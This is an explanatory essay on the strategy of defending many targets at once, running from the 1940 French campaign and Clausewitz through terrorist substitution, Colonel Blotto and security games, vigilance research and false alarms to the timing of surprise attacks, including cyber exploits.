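On 15 May the war minister, Édouard Daladier, told Gamelin to counterattack at once. "With what? I don't have the reserves," Gamelin replied, according to Intersec (2024). It adds that Gamelin had broken French doctrine by committing the reserve before he knew where the main attack was. The next day in Paris, Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, asked him where the reserve was. Gamelin answered "Aucune" ("none"), according to WW2 Today's *Destination Dunkirk*.

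This was not quite true, since France had three heavy armored divisions that could have struck back. But they arrived in pieces at different railway stations and kept running out of fuel. Some of their heavy tanks left the Sedan area to relieve La Ferté, a small Maginot fort that the Germans were attacking as a diversion. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, Georges also assumed at first that the Germans would turn southeast, behind the Maginot Line, when they were heading for the Channel. A reserve at Reims would have had a much shorter journey, but Georges might still have sent it the wrong way.

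### Did the Maginot Line fail?

The Maginot Line is often cited as an example of an expensive defense that gives a false sense of security. The usual argument is that France paid for fortifications that the Germans then bypassed.

However, the French had wanted the Germans to go around the Maginot Line. The defenses were fairly effective where the Germans did attack the forts. La Ferté, isolated at the end of the line, held out for four days, and its entire crew of 107 died. The Germans did not launch a large attack on the main line until 14 June, the day they entered Paris, and by then French troops were already retreating. On this reading, the line channeled the attack as planned, and Gamelin lost the campaign by sending his reserve to the wrong place.

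The second reading explains more of what happened, but it leaves out how many men France kept at the line. Ng reports that 36 French divisions were there, facing about 19 German ones. Subtracting these from Shuster's totals leaves 115 Allied and 116 German divisions on the rest of the front. The whole Allied advantage in numbers was therefore behind the strongest fortifications in Europe. This calculation is rough, because historians count divisions differently and some fortress troops could not have fought elsewhere. But if the line was meant to save men, France defeated that purpose by keeping nearly twice as many divisions there as the Germans did.

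Channeling an attack also helps only if the defender is strong on every route the attack can still take. The Maginot Line left the Germans two main routes, the Belgian plain and the Ardennes, and Gamelin prepared to fight in strength on only one. Joffre had made an equally serious mistake in 1914, but he had time to move troops and recover on the Marne. In 1940 the gap widened much faster (a larger g in the formula), which left less time for the reserve to arrive.

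### Clausewitz on positions that an enemy can pass

Clausewitz expected most attackers to seek out the defender's army, partly because some routes suit an attacker much better than others. A defender who occupies the best route forces the attacker either to fight there or to take a worse one. Gamelin reasoned similarly about the Belgian plain. But the alternative route may be only slightly worse, or may become the better one once the defender's army has gone to guard the first.

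If the enemy does pass, Clausewitz, in *Defence of a Theatre of War*, gives the defender five choices:

- Split his army, so that one part is sure to meet the enemy and the other can come to its support.
- Hurry the whole army sideways to get in front of the enemy again.
- Attack the enemy's flank with the whole army.
- Cut the enemy's supply lines.
- Invade the enemy's own territory in return.

Clausewitz preferred that the defender attack the flank of an army marching past him. Such an army exposes its line of retreat, and it cannot prepare properly both to keep advancing and to turn and fight at any moment. The defender knows the country and can choose when to strike. If he splits his army, he weakens the first blow, and if he marches hastily, he may arrive too late and have to fight on bad ground. Cutting supplies usually works too slowly against an enemy who wants a quick decision, and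 Clausewitz thought a counter-invasion made sense only in unusual cases.

Clausewitz's example was the campaign of 1806, when a Prussian army stood behind the river Saale, to one side of Napoleon's road to Berlin. Napoleon considered it too dangerous to pass and attacked it instead. The Prussian commander, the Duke of Brunswick, hesitated and moved too late, and the Prussians lost the battles of Jena and Auerstedt. In *Flank Positions*, Clausewitz concluded that waiting beside the enemy's route is one of the best methods against a cautious opponent but extremely risky against a bold one.

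The German advance in 1940 offered the kind of target Clausewitz had in mind, a long corridor with enemies on both sides. A British participant quoted in the official history on ibiblio thought the only remedy was for the Allied armies in the north to strike south across it. The British attacked near Arras on 21 May, but with 83 tanks and, according to Weapons and Warfare, little more than two battalions of infantry. The attack alarmed the Germans but did not cut the corridor. Clausewitz's answer requires a large army that is free to move. Forts cannot replace such an army, and the heavy guns of the Maginot Line could reach only 10 to 12 kilometers.

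In chapter 13 of the Project Gutenberg translation, Clausewitz warns against putting the main army even in an unassailable camp if the enemy can safely march past it to a capital or another decisive target. In Book VII (HackerNoon's *Attack on Defensive Positions*), he writes that it is a mistake for attackers to attack a position if they can get what they want without doing so.

### Thin lines everywhere

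A defender who worries about being bypassed may want to put some troops on every road. Clausewitz called such a chain of posts a cordon and thought it could stop only a weak attack, by an enemy with either few men or little determination. But he argued in *The Cordon* that a barrier like the Great Wall of China, though it could not stop every raid, made raids harder and therefore rarer.

He also explained how sensible generals end up with a cordon they never planned. Each local commander asks to hold one more nearby hill or bridge to make his post safer. Every request is reasonable, but together they use up the army. A passive enemy can leave this weakness unexploited for years. Prince Henry of Prussia won praise for his campaigns in the Seven Years' War even though he had strung out his posts in what Clausewitz called "cobwebs". In Clausewitz's view, the prince could risk this because he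 knew that his opponent would not attempt anything decisive.

Clausewitz was harsher about continuous fortified lines, which he called "the worst kind of cordon war". A ditch and a rampart hardly delay thousands of men unless defenders fire on them, and an army can cover only a short distance with effective fire. An attacker can therefore go around a short line and break through a long one. At Denain in 1712, the French marshal Villars broke through lines held by Prince Eugene of Savoy, and Clausewitz, in *Attack on Cordon Lines*, considered the loss equal to a complete defeat. He doubted that anyone would build such lines again, but the French later built the Maginot Line, which concrete and modern artillery made far stronger than the ones he knew. The Germans still defeated it by going around it, as he expected attackers to do with a short line.

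### When terrorists change their methods

Terrorists can also get around a defense by changing their method of attack, which economists call substitution. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses with scarce resources. If one kind of attack starts to require more resources, the groups do more of another.

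The best-known case is the screening of airline passengers. In January 1973 American airports began using metal detectors on all passengers, and hijackings fell sharply. William Landes, another economist, estimated in 1978 that without screening, and with the chance of catching hijackers no higher than in 1972, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings of American aircraft from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that occurred.

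Landes studied only hijackings, whereas *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) covers several kinds of transnational attacks, using quarterly counts from 1968 to 1988. Enders and Sandler tested whether these counts shifted when governments introduced any of six policies. They used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges in buildings increased.

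The fall in hijackings is easier to attribute to the detectors than the rise in other attacks. Assassinations and kidnappings could have increased in the 1970s for many reasons, and the data cover only twenty quarters before the detectors were introduced. Those quarters included a worldwide wave of hijackings that might have subsided anyway, and in February 1973 the United States and Cuba, a favorite destination for hijackers, agreed to prosecute or return them. Public Safety Canada's summary of a systematic review similarly reports that detectors reduce hijackings and may displace some attacks, but that high-quality studies of counterterrorism are almost completely absent. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates such measures, calls airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings.

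The detectors could still be worthwhile despite some substitution. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had earlier compared four policies, including new American laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya, and found that metal detectors were the most successful.

### What hardening one route gains

A defender can gain even if every attacker switches to another kind of attack. Suppose a group has a budget of 100 and wants to do as much harm as possible. A hijacking costs 10 and does 5 units of harm, while a kidnapping costs 20 and does 6. The group carries out ten hijackings and does 50 units of harm. Detectors then raise the cost of a hijacking to 25. The group could now carry out only four hijackings, which would do 20 units of harm, so it switches to five kidnappings and does 30. The detectors have reduced the harm by 20 units, rather than the 30 expected if the group had kept hijacking.

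Better detectors would bring no further benefit, because the group already prefers kidnapping once a hijacking costs about 17. Any additional money should go toward making kidnapping harder. Dividing a budget among many targets is a problem for game theory. Making the first route harder helps little when the next is almost as good, as is often the case in software, where an attacker may have thousands of openings to try.

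In this example, substitution can cancel some of the gain but never leave the defender worse off. The group was already using the most harmful method available to it, so any method it switches to must do less harm. This reasoning fails if the attacker wants something other than harm, such as publicity or ransom. A group might prefer a hijacking that gets worldwide attention and kills nobody, and turn to assassination when it can no longer get on the plane. Todd Sandler, Enders's co-author, thought something like this had happened when governments made buildings more secure. According to NSF, the US science agency, he concluded that terrorists who attacked people instead may have carried out fewer attacks but done more harm to people.

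## Dividing forces across targets in Blotto and security games

The terrorists in the hijacking example could see which kind of attack had become harder before they switched to another, but often neither side can see what the other has done. A general sends divisions to a front without knowing where the enemy's have gone, and a company divides its security staff among its systems before an intruder picks one to attack. Mathematicians have studied this problem for a century through a game about a fictional officer called Colonel Blotto.

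### The Colonel Blotto game

Two players each divide a fixed budget of force among n battlefields without seeing the other's choices, and whoever sends more to a field wins it. In the simplest version, every field is worth the same and each player wants to win as many as possible.

Suppose each colonel has 12 battalions to divide among three fields. If one sends four to each, an opponent who expects this can send (6, 6, 0) and win two fields. But (6, 6, 0) loses two fields to (7, 0, 5), which loses two to (0, 6, 6). An opponent who knows a fixed plan can always beat it by abandoning the field where it puts the most battalions and slightly outnumbering it on the other two.

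Each colonel therefore does best with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random among several plans with fixed probabilities. His opponent may know the probabilities but cannot tell which plan he will face.

The French mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921 and solved it for equal budgets and three fields. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace the colonel's name to a 1950 research memorandum for the US Air Force, which solved the game for unequal budgets but only two fields. More than fifty years later, Roberson (2006), in *The Colonel Blotto game*, solved it for unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable fields.

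Let X be the weaker side's budget and Y the stronger side's. If X/Y is between 2/n and 1, the weaker side expects to win a share of the fields equal to

X/(2Y)

or half the ratio of the budgets. An attacker with 10 units against a defender's 20 can thus expect to win a quarter of the fields, or 2.5 out of ten. If the defender simply put two units on every field, an attacker who knew this could send slightly more than two units to each of four fields and win all four.

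The formula follows from how the stronger side randomizes. It sends each field an amount between zero and 2Y/n, with every amount equally likely. Each unit the weaker side adds to a field therefore raises its chance of winning there by n/(2Y), whichever field it chooses. With X units, it can expect to win at most nX/(2Y) of the n fields, however it divides its forces. The weaker side's best response is to leave some fields empty and concentrate its forces on the rest.

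The hard part is making the random amounts add up to exactly the budget every time. Many later models avoid this with a variant called the General Lotto game, in which each side has to stay within its budget only on average.

Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, gives the payoffs for somewhat weaker players. With ten fields, a colonel with 15 percent of his opponent's budget expects to win 6.7 percent of them, a little less than the 7.5 percent the simple formula gives. With less than a tenth of the budget he wins nothing, because his opponent can outnumber his whole army at every field at once.

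### When the attacker needs only one target

In Blotto, players score for each field they win, so a defender who loses a quarter of the fields still scores for the other three quarters. The defender does far worse in a weakest-link contest, where losing one field means losing everything.

Paarporn and Marden present the solution for budgets that hold on average. If the defender has X and the attacker has Y, the chance that the defender holds all n targets is

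X/(2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise

These are the odds the defender would face in an ordinary Lotto game against an opponent with n times the attacker's budget. With equal budgets and ten targets, the defender holds every target 5 percent of the time. The defender needs ten times the attacker's budget for an even chance of holding them all, and a hundred times for a 95 percent chance. The defender's best strategy is to draw one random amount and put that same amount on every target. The attacker's best strategy is to pick one target at random and send everything there.

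The result depends heavily on the rule that the attacker must stay within his budget only on average. If he could never exceed it, a defender with ten times as much could match his entire force at all ten targets and never lose. The defender's chance falls to 50 percent because the attacker can save up, staying home on some days and attacking with twice his usual strength on others. The averaged version therefore better describes a patient attacker, while the strict version better describes one who has to use what he has now.

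In *Suicide Terrorism and the Weakest Link*, Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2009) apply the weakest-link contest to terrorism and quote the IRA's statement after the Brighton bombing. They argue that the public often judges a government by whether it stops every attack, so one successful attack can outweigh any number of foiled plots. Their examples include the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, which came three days before the Spanish government lost an election it had expected to win.

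However, a defender in this model who has lost one target has nothing left to lose, while real governments still care very much about preventing a second bombing. The weakest-link contest suits a pipeline that stops when one section breaks, or a secret stored in several places, better than a long terrorist campaign in which each attack kills more people.

### When defenders give up

Players in these games can't use their budgets for anything else. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) instead let each side choose how much money to spend, none of which it gets back. They found that a defender with many fronts expects to gain nothing from fighting, even with an advantage at each front, and sometimes surrenders without spending anything.

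Let v_D be what holding all n targets is worth to the defender, and v_A what taking one is worth to the attacker. Clark and Konrad assume that each target works like a lottery, in which a side that does 60 percent of the spending there has a 60 percent chance of winning. The defender always protects every target if v_D is at least (n − 1)v_A. Otherwise he protects them all with probability

v_D / ((n − 1)v_A)

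and the rest of the time leaves them all undefended. Partial protection is pointless because losing any target loses the prize.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, remove the luck, so that whoever spends more at a target wins it for certain, as in an auction. The defender now always fights only if v_D is at least nv_A, and otherwise fights with probability v_D/(nv_A). When v_D exceeds nv_A, the attacker sometimes does not attack.

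The two models differ most in how the attacker behaves. In the lottery version he attacks every target, because the first few units sent to each one raise his chances the most. In the auction version he attacks at most one target, chosen at random. A small force is useless in this version if the defender has sent slightly more, and the defender can coordinate his random amounts across the targets so that the attacker never does better by attacking several.

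Kovenock and Roberson also consider redundant groups of targets, which survive as long as one member survives, such as copies of the same records. To destroy such a group, an attacker has to beat the defender at every target in it. Adding a target therefore helps the defender if it is a backup, but hurts him if everything else depends on it.

### Attack and defense in the laboratory

In *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) tested both models on 96 students at Purdue University. Each pair of students competed over four targets, using tokens worth real money. Holding all four was worth 200 tokens to the defender, and taking one was worth 40 or 80 to the attacker. The students switched roles halfway through each set of 20 rounds and met a new, randomly chosen opponent every round.

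| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker wins, predicted | Attacker wins, actual | Attacker hits one target or none | Defender covers all four | Defender covers none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | 54% | 92% | 5% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | 51% | 84% | 12% |
| Auction, 40 | 40% | 33% | 89% | 87% | 6% |
| Auction, 80 | 69% | 68% | 81% | 62% | 30% |

Defenders gave up roughly as often as predicted. In the conditions with the larger prize for the attacker, they were predicted to give up 17 percent of the time under the lottery rule and 37.5 percent under the auction rule, and they did so 12 and 30 percent of the time. In the other two conditions they were predicted never to give up, and they rarely did. Both sides spent more than predicted in every condition, which is common in experiments of this kind.

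Attackers under the lottery rule were predicted to attack all four targets every time, but did so in only 24 to 32 percent of rounds. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on the one success they need. Among all players, attacking one target earned about as much as attacking four. Concentrating seemed to reduce attackers' earnings only in a comparison that excluded players who had spent far too much.

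The results for the auction rule therefore support the theory less than they appear to. Attackers also chose a single target in the game where that was the wrong strategy, so they may have done so under the auction rule because it was the obvious choice.

*Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012) reports another experiment, in which the attacks come one after another. The attacker gets up to n battles and needs to win only one. Each side decides how much to spend on a battle after seeing the result of the last, and the bigger spender wins. In theory, the defender should fight only if his prize is more than n − 1 times the attacker's, and should otherwise give up at the start.

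With three battles and prizes of 150 for the defender and 50 for the attacker, the defender should have a 50 percent chance of winning the first battle, 75 percent in the second and 83 percent in the third. His chances improve because each victory leaves fewer battles to fight for the same prize, so he has more reason to fight the next one. His chance of winning all three and surviving the siege is 31 percent. If his prize is only 100, he should surrender immediately.

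The defenders won 41 percent of the sieges with the larger prize and 29 percent with the smaller one. The theory correctly predicted that a bigger prize would help the defender, but it was badly wrong about surrender. Both sides also spent more as the end approached, although the theory predicted that attackers would spend less. Students playing for a few dollars are a poor substitute for generals, but the results suggest that an attacker should not count on a defender giving up when the theory predicts it.

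### Random patrols under observation

In Blotto games, the two sides move at the same time, but terrorists and burglars can often watch a place for weeks before attacking. Researchers model this with Stackelberg security games, in which the defender commits to a random pattern of coverage, and the attacker studies the pattern and then chooses a target. The attacker learns how often each place has a guard, but not where the guard will be on the day of the attack.

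Suppose a defender has one guard and three targets worth 10, 8 and 4. When the attacker hits a target, the defender loses the target's full value if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the guard always stands at the first target, the attacker hits the second and the defender loses 8.

The defender can do better by moving the guard at random between the first two targets so that both are equally unattractive. If L is the expected loss from an attack on either, the first needs coverage of 1 − L/10 and the second 1 − L/8. With a single guard, these must add up to 1:

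(1 − L/10) + (1 − L/8) = 1

This gives L = 4.44, with the guard at the first target 56 percent of the time and at the second 44 percent. The third target gets no coverage because the attacker would gain only 4 there even if success were certain. Random coverage cuts the expected loss almost in half without adding a guard.

Dividing the guard's time equally among all three targets would be worse, with an expected loss of 6.67 at the first target. A second guard would reduce the loss to about 2.11, and the third target would then be worth protecting 47 percent of the time.

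The defender can safely publish these percentages but has to hide where the guard is each day. If the attacker can look before striking, he will attack whichever target is unguarded. The expected loss is then 8.89, which is worse than leaving the guard at the more valuable target permanently. Random patrols help only when the attacker must choose a target before he can see where the guard is.

The political scientist Robert Powell applied similar reasoning to terrorism in two articles published in 2007. In his models, the defender spends money to make sites harder to attack, and the attacker then chooses one site. The defender should spend first on the site with the largest expected loss until that loss equals the second largest, then on both sites together until their losses equal the third largest, and so on. In the example with the guard, the first 20 percentage points of coverage go to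 the target worth 10 and reduce its expected loss to 8. The other 80 points reduce the losses at both targets together, with about 36 going to the first and 44 to the second.

In Powell's second article, the defender knows which sites are weak and the attacker does not. Kovenock and Roberson describe the defender's dilemma: if he protects the weakest site most heavily, the attacker can infer where it is. Powell concluded that secrecy generally matters more than protecting weak sites when they are no easier to improve than strong ones. The defender should then divide his spending the same way regardless of which sites are weak.

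All of these calculations require a list of targets. Suppose the defender in the example had overlooked a fourth target worth 9. The attacker would go there, and the defender would lose more than twice the 4.44 he had planned for. A wrong estimate of what the attacker wants causes the same kind of loss, since the defender then balances the wrong numbers.

### Los Angeles airport and the Coast Guard

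Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game called ARMOR in 2007. It produced random schedules for vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in the terminals, giving more coverage to places where an attack would do more harm. In 2011, the US Coast Guard introduced a similar system, PROTECT, for its harbor patrols in Boston and later used it in other ports.

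ARMOR's developers tested its schedules mainly against simulated attackers, comparing them with simpler random schedules. Police opinions and checkpoint arrest records provided some evidence from the airport, but arrests for carrying guns or drugs do not show whether a terrorist who had studied the airport would have stayed away.

The evaluation of PROTECT came closer to answering that question. Its developers compared patrols before and after the change and found that the old schedules had a weekly pattern that an observer could have learned. A Coast Guard team playing attackers also judged the new patrols a stronger deterrent, although the number of boats had not increased.

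This is reasonable evidence that the patrols became harder to predict. It does not show how many attacks PROTECT prevented, because terrorist attacks on any one harbor are so rare that several quiet years would be likely under either schedule. The mock attackers' judgment about deterrence is also less reliable than a count of failed attempts.

### Attackers who make mistakes

The standard security game assumes that the attacker calculates perfectly. PROTECT was an early exception, since it used a quantal response model, in which the attacker usually prefers better targets but sometimes picks worse ones. If U_j is what he expects to gain from target j, he chooses it with a probability proportional to

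exp(λU_j)

When λ is zero he chooses completely at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to always choosing the best target.

In the example with three targets, whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses. Because the guard moves at random, the defender's average loss is at most 4.44 whichever target the attacker chooses, so the attacker's mistakes cannot hurt the defender. They can when the two sides value things differently. Suppose an attacker finds two computers equally tempting, but the defender's loss would be 2 for one and 10 for the other. In the standard model, analysts assume that an undecided attacker will pick the one that suits the defender, so they count the loss as 2. If he flips a coin, the average loss is 6.

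In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulated computer networks with real software flaws. The defender places decoys to trap an intruder, and the intruder chooses one machine to attack. In a network of 16 machines, a plan made for a perfect attacker had a predicted loss of 76.92 points, but the actual loss was about 77.4 against attackers who made mistakes. With an older system for scoring the severity of the flaws, the predicted loss was 63.1 and the actual loss about 80.

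They compared this plan with plans designed for an imperfect attacker. Those plans did better in all 144 tests, even when the designer had misjudged how often the attacker would make mistakes. In the network of 16 machines with the newer scores, the benefit was at most 0.49 points, or less than 1 percent. Larger gains, of 46 to 175 percent, came from 25 variations of the game with different rewards and costs.

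The plan for imperfect attackers lost slightly, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, to attackers who always or usually made the best choice, so a defender risks little by using it. However, all the attackers were computer models, and an expert intruder may make mistakes that none of these models includes. The safest conclusion is only that a defender should not assume ties will go his way.

### AI spending across many surfaces

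Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds AI to the problem of defending many points at once. Bono uses "surface" for each separate part of an organization that an intruder could attack, such as its email or its cloud accounts. Both sides can invest in AI, and the chance of a breach on one surface is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side invests, h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, d is the defender's investment, and s measures how much information about threats the defender can process. The last term, δ, is the protection each unit of defensive investment brings. It falls as the attacker invests, because he aims his own AI at the defenses he finds. Bono calls this fall the adversarial discount.

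Suppose q₀ is 20 percent. If the defender invests enough to make δds equal to 3, the chance of a breach drops to about 6 percent. An attacker who then doubles the strength of his attacks raises that chance to 11 percent. If his AI also halves the effectiveness of the defense, the chance rises to 17 percent, close to the original 20. The more defense the defender has deployed, the more the attacker gains from learning to evade it.

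With N surfaces, the defender's capacity to process information may have to stretch over all of them. Bono compares the effect of a little more AI on each side with an "arms race ratio". When neither side has invested yet and the same capacity has to cover every surface, the ratio is

R₀ = αN / (δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1)))

where α is how much the first unit of AI strengthens the attack, and δ₀ is the value of δ before the attacker invests. The important term is γ, which measures how far a warning on one surface helps to detect attacks on the others. It runs from 0, if each surface learns nothing from the rest, to 1, if every warning is equally useful everywhere. A ratio below 1 means that an extra unit of AI helps the defender more than the attacker.

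If α/(δ₀s) is 0.5, a defender with one surface has a ratio of 0.5. The table shows how the ratio changes as the number of surfaces grows.

| Surfaces | No shared warnings (γ = 0) | Slight sharing (γ = 0.1) | Half sharing (γ = 0.5) | Full sharing (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Without sharing, the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to the number of surfaces, N. Any amount of sharing caps this advantage. Bono concludes that full sharing neutralizes the attacker's advantage from having more surfaces to attack, because the ratio no longer depends on N.

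That conclusion is too strong if the attacker needs only one breach. Full sharing keeps the risk on each surface from rising as the organization grows, but a larger organization still has more surfaces that might fail. With a 6 percent risk on each of ten surfaces, the chance of at least one breach is about 45 percent. Sharing warnings makes AI a better investment for the defender, but the defender still faces a weakest-link contest.

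The model also treats all surfaces as identical and takes γ as given, although connecting a company's monitoring systems costs money and may be slow. Bono expects the discount to shrink but not disappear if defenders use AI to find and fix their own flaws first, because repairs have to avoid disrupting working systems.

Attackers may also adapt to shared warnings. A complicated attack across several surfaces gives the defender more chances to connect the evidence, as in Bejtlich's intruder's dilemma. Bono shows that if the defender is good enough at connecting it, the attacker may do better with a simpler attack on one surface. A government determined to get into a particular network would probably switch to a simpler attack instead of giving up.

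Bono then considers an attacker who can choose among many organizations. An organization that protects itself better may only divert the attacker to another, so each has a reason to spend more on defense than is good for the group. By contrast, organizations share too few warnings with each other, because everyone benefits but each contributor bears its own costs. Bono argues for both effects from general economic reasoning rather than deriving them from the model, which contains only one defender.

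## Choosing when to strike and the cost of staying alert

Most of these games treat an attack as a single event, so they leave out what the defender spends while nobody is attacking. Keeping one guard at one door around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, more than four full-time jobs. If that costs £4,000 a week and the attack comes after three years, the defender has spent £624,000 on the door. An attacker who lived at home and worked an ordinary job during those years may have spent almost nothing on waiting.

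Guards who are alert most of the time are still vulnerable to an attacker who can choose when to strike. If they are alert on nine nights out of ten, an attacker who picks a night at random will usually meet alert guards, but one who can recognize the tenth night from outside can always avoid them. He can wait for a holiday, a storm or a change of shift. Computer security has the same imbalance. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* points out that security staff have to work at times that don't disrupt the business, while an intruder can act in the middle of the night or at the busiest hour of the day.

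### Watching for something that rarely happens

Readiness also drops while guards are at their posts. In 1943 the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he reproduced the operators' working conditions in a laboratory. Volunteers watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank white surface, one step every second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step, which it did twelve times in twenty minutes. In a two-hour session, their accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

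A half-hour break completely restored the volunteers' performance, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Telling them to be on high alert while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone" made no difference, but their performance rose sharply when they got a telephone message asking them to try harder. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If they are right, a commander should rotate his guards instead of urging them to pay attention. However, if guards rest for half an hour after every half hour on watch, he needs twice as many of them.

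Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Tired observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, they may see it as well as before but become more reluctant to report it, or they may stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate trace the dispute to 1963, when two pairs of researchers published opposite results. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies that support reluctance and lapses of attention more than weaker perception. Reluctance should be the easiest to correct, because a commander can tell guards to report anything doubtful, but he will then get more false alarms.

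Mackworth's volunteers had 36 skips an hour to look for, but a guard may go years without seeing an attack. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied much rarer targets by having volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures similar to luggage X-rays. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

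*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes this problem from Mackworth's because his signals vanished in a moment, while people who screen images can look for as long as they like. They still miss rare targets, partly because "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer. At Wolfe's lowest target rate, someone who gave that answer for every image would be right 99 percent of the time.

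Training doesn't remove the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for airport baggage screeners. The figure for screeners comes from undercover tests in which people tried to get fake weapons past them, so rarity is only part of the explanation. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to take longer. Only one helped. The researchers inserted short periods in which targets were common and the volunteers learned whether they had been right, though this also increased false alarms. Using this remedy outside the laboratory would mean planting fake weapons or staging mock break-ins.

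### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good alarm is usually wrong if attacks are rare. Suppose an attack comes on one night in 1,000. The alarm sounds on 99 percent of nights with an attack and on 1 percent of nights without one. Over 1,000 nights, it will sound about once for a real attack (0.99 times on average) and about ten times for nothing (999 × 0.01 = 9.99). The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

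0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99) = 9 percent

or about one in eleven.

Catching more attacks would hardly make the alarm more reliable, since an alarm that never missed one would still be right only one time in eleven. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would make about half the alarms real. If a second, independent alarm of the same quality also sounded, the chance of a real attack would rise to 91 percent, but a defender who waited for both would miss 2 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent.

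An alarm that is right one time in eleven is still useful, because it raises the estimated chance of an attack from 0.1 percent to 9 percent. By the earlier rule for precautions, a response is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss more than about eleven times its cost. Sending someone to look usually meets this standard. But there is a 39 percent chance that the first ten alarms will all be false, and by then the guards may have stopped responding, even though the eleventh alarm is as likely to be real as the first.

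### Israel in May and October 1973

Israel depended on reservists in 1973, so going on alert meant taking people away from their jobs. Egypt had a large standing army along the Suez Canal and could exercise it there at little extra cost.

In the spring of 1973, Egypt seemed to be preparing to attack Israel across the Suez Canal. The head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness and called up some reservists, at a cost usually given as about $10 million. No attack came, and the army stood down in August. Egypt kept holding exercises and repeatedly called up reservists and sent them home.

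When Egyptian troops gathered at the canal again that autumn, ostensibly for another exercise, Zeira again thought war unlikely, and his opinion carried more weight because he had been right in May. Israel did not begin a general mobilization until the morning of 6 October, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two that afternoon. Israel eventually drove both armies back, but some 2,600 of its soldiers died.

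The May alert was cheap compared with the war. If mobilizing a few days earlier in October would have saved Israel even $1 billion, spending another $10 million was worthwhile if the chance of war was above 1 percent. Money was probably not the main obstacle. Zeira and his analysts held firm beliefs about what Egypt needed before it would fight, and people start to doubt call-ups when a country mobilizes its reserves every few months.

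It is also unclear whether the May alarm was false. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, later wrote that he had not intended to attack then and had staged the preparations to mislead Israel. Other accounts suggest that he seriously considered a spring attack and postponed it. A defender who mobilizes and sees no attack can't easily tell whether the warning was wrong or the mobilization deterred the enemy. If he counts every such case as a false alarm, he will trust his warnings too little.

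### When to use a surprise

An attacker who can wait has to decide what to wait for. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled Germany's spies in Britain and could have used them to tell Germany an important lie at any time. It saved its biggest deception for the Normandy landings of 1944, because the Germans would stop trusting the spies once they discovered the lie.

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, illustrates the choice of when to use surprise with a dice game. Each roll represents the current stakes, and the player has to pay to stay in the game while he waits for a better roll. If he uses his surprise whatever he rolls, he can expect to win $7. If he waits for at least a three, he can expect $8.25, the best result. Waiting for a five or six brings only $6, and waiting for a six loses $3 on average.

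Axelrod also saw how to remove the incentive to wait. Treaties often have several stages, such as a troop withdrawal over several years. If all the stages matter about equally, neither side gains by saving a betrayal for one of them.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, apply the idea to secret methods of breaking into computers. They describe each method by two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it now. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if he does. Let s be the stakes this year, V the long-run value of having the method, and w the value today of a gain of 1 next year. Using the method now brings s + wSV, and saving it brings wPV. The attacker should therefore use it when

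s > w(P − S)V

The right-hand side is the future value he gives up by using it. V itself depends on the lowest stakes, T, at which he is willing to act. If G(T) is his average gain when he does act, then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

The table gives some of their results for stakes that vary like the roll of a die, with w = 0.9.

| Persistence (P) | Stealth (S) | Use it when the stakes are at least | Value (V) |
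|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 9.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |

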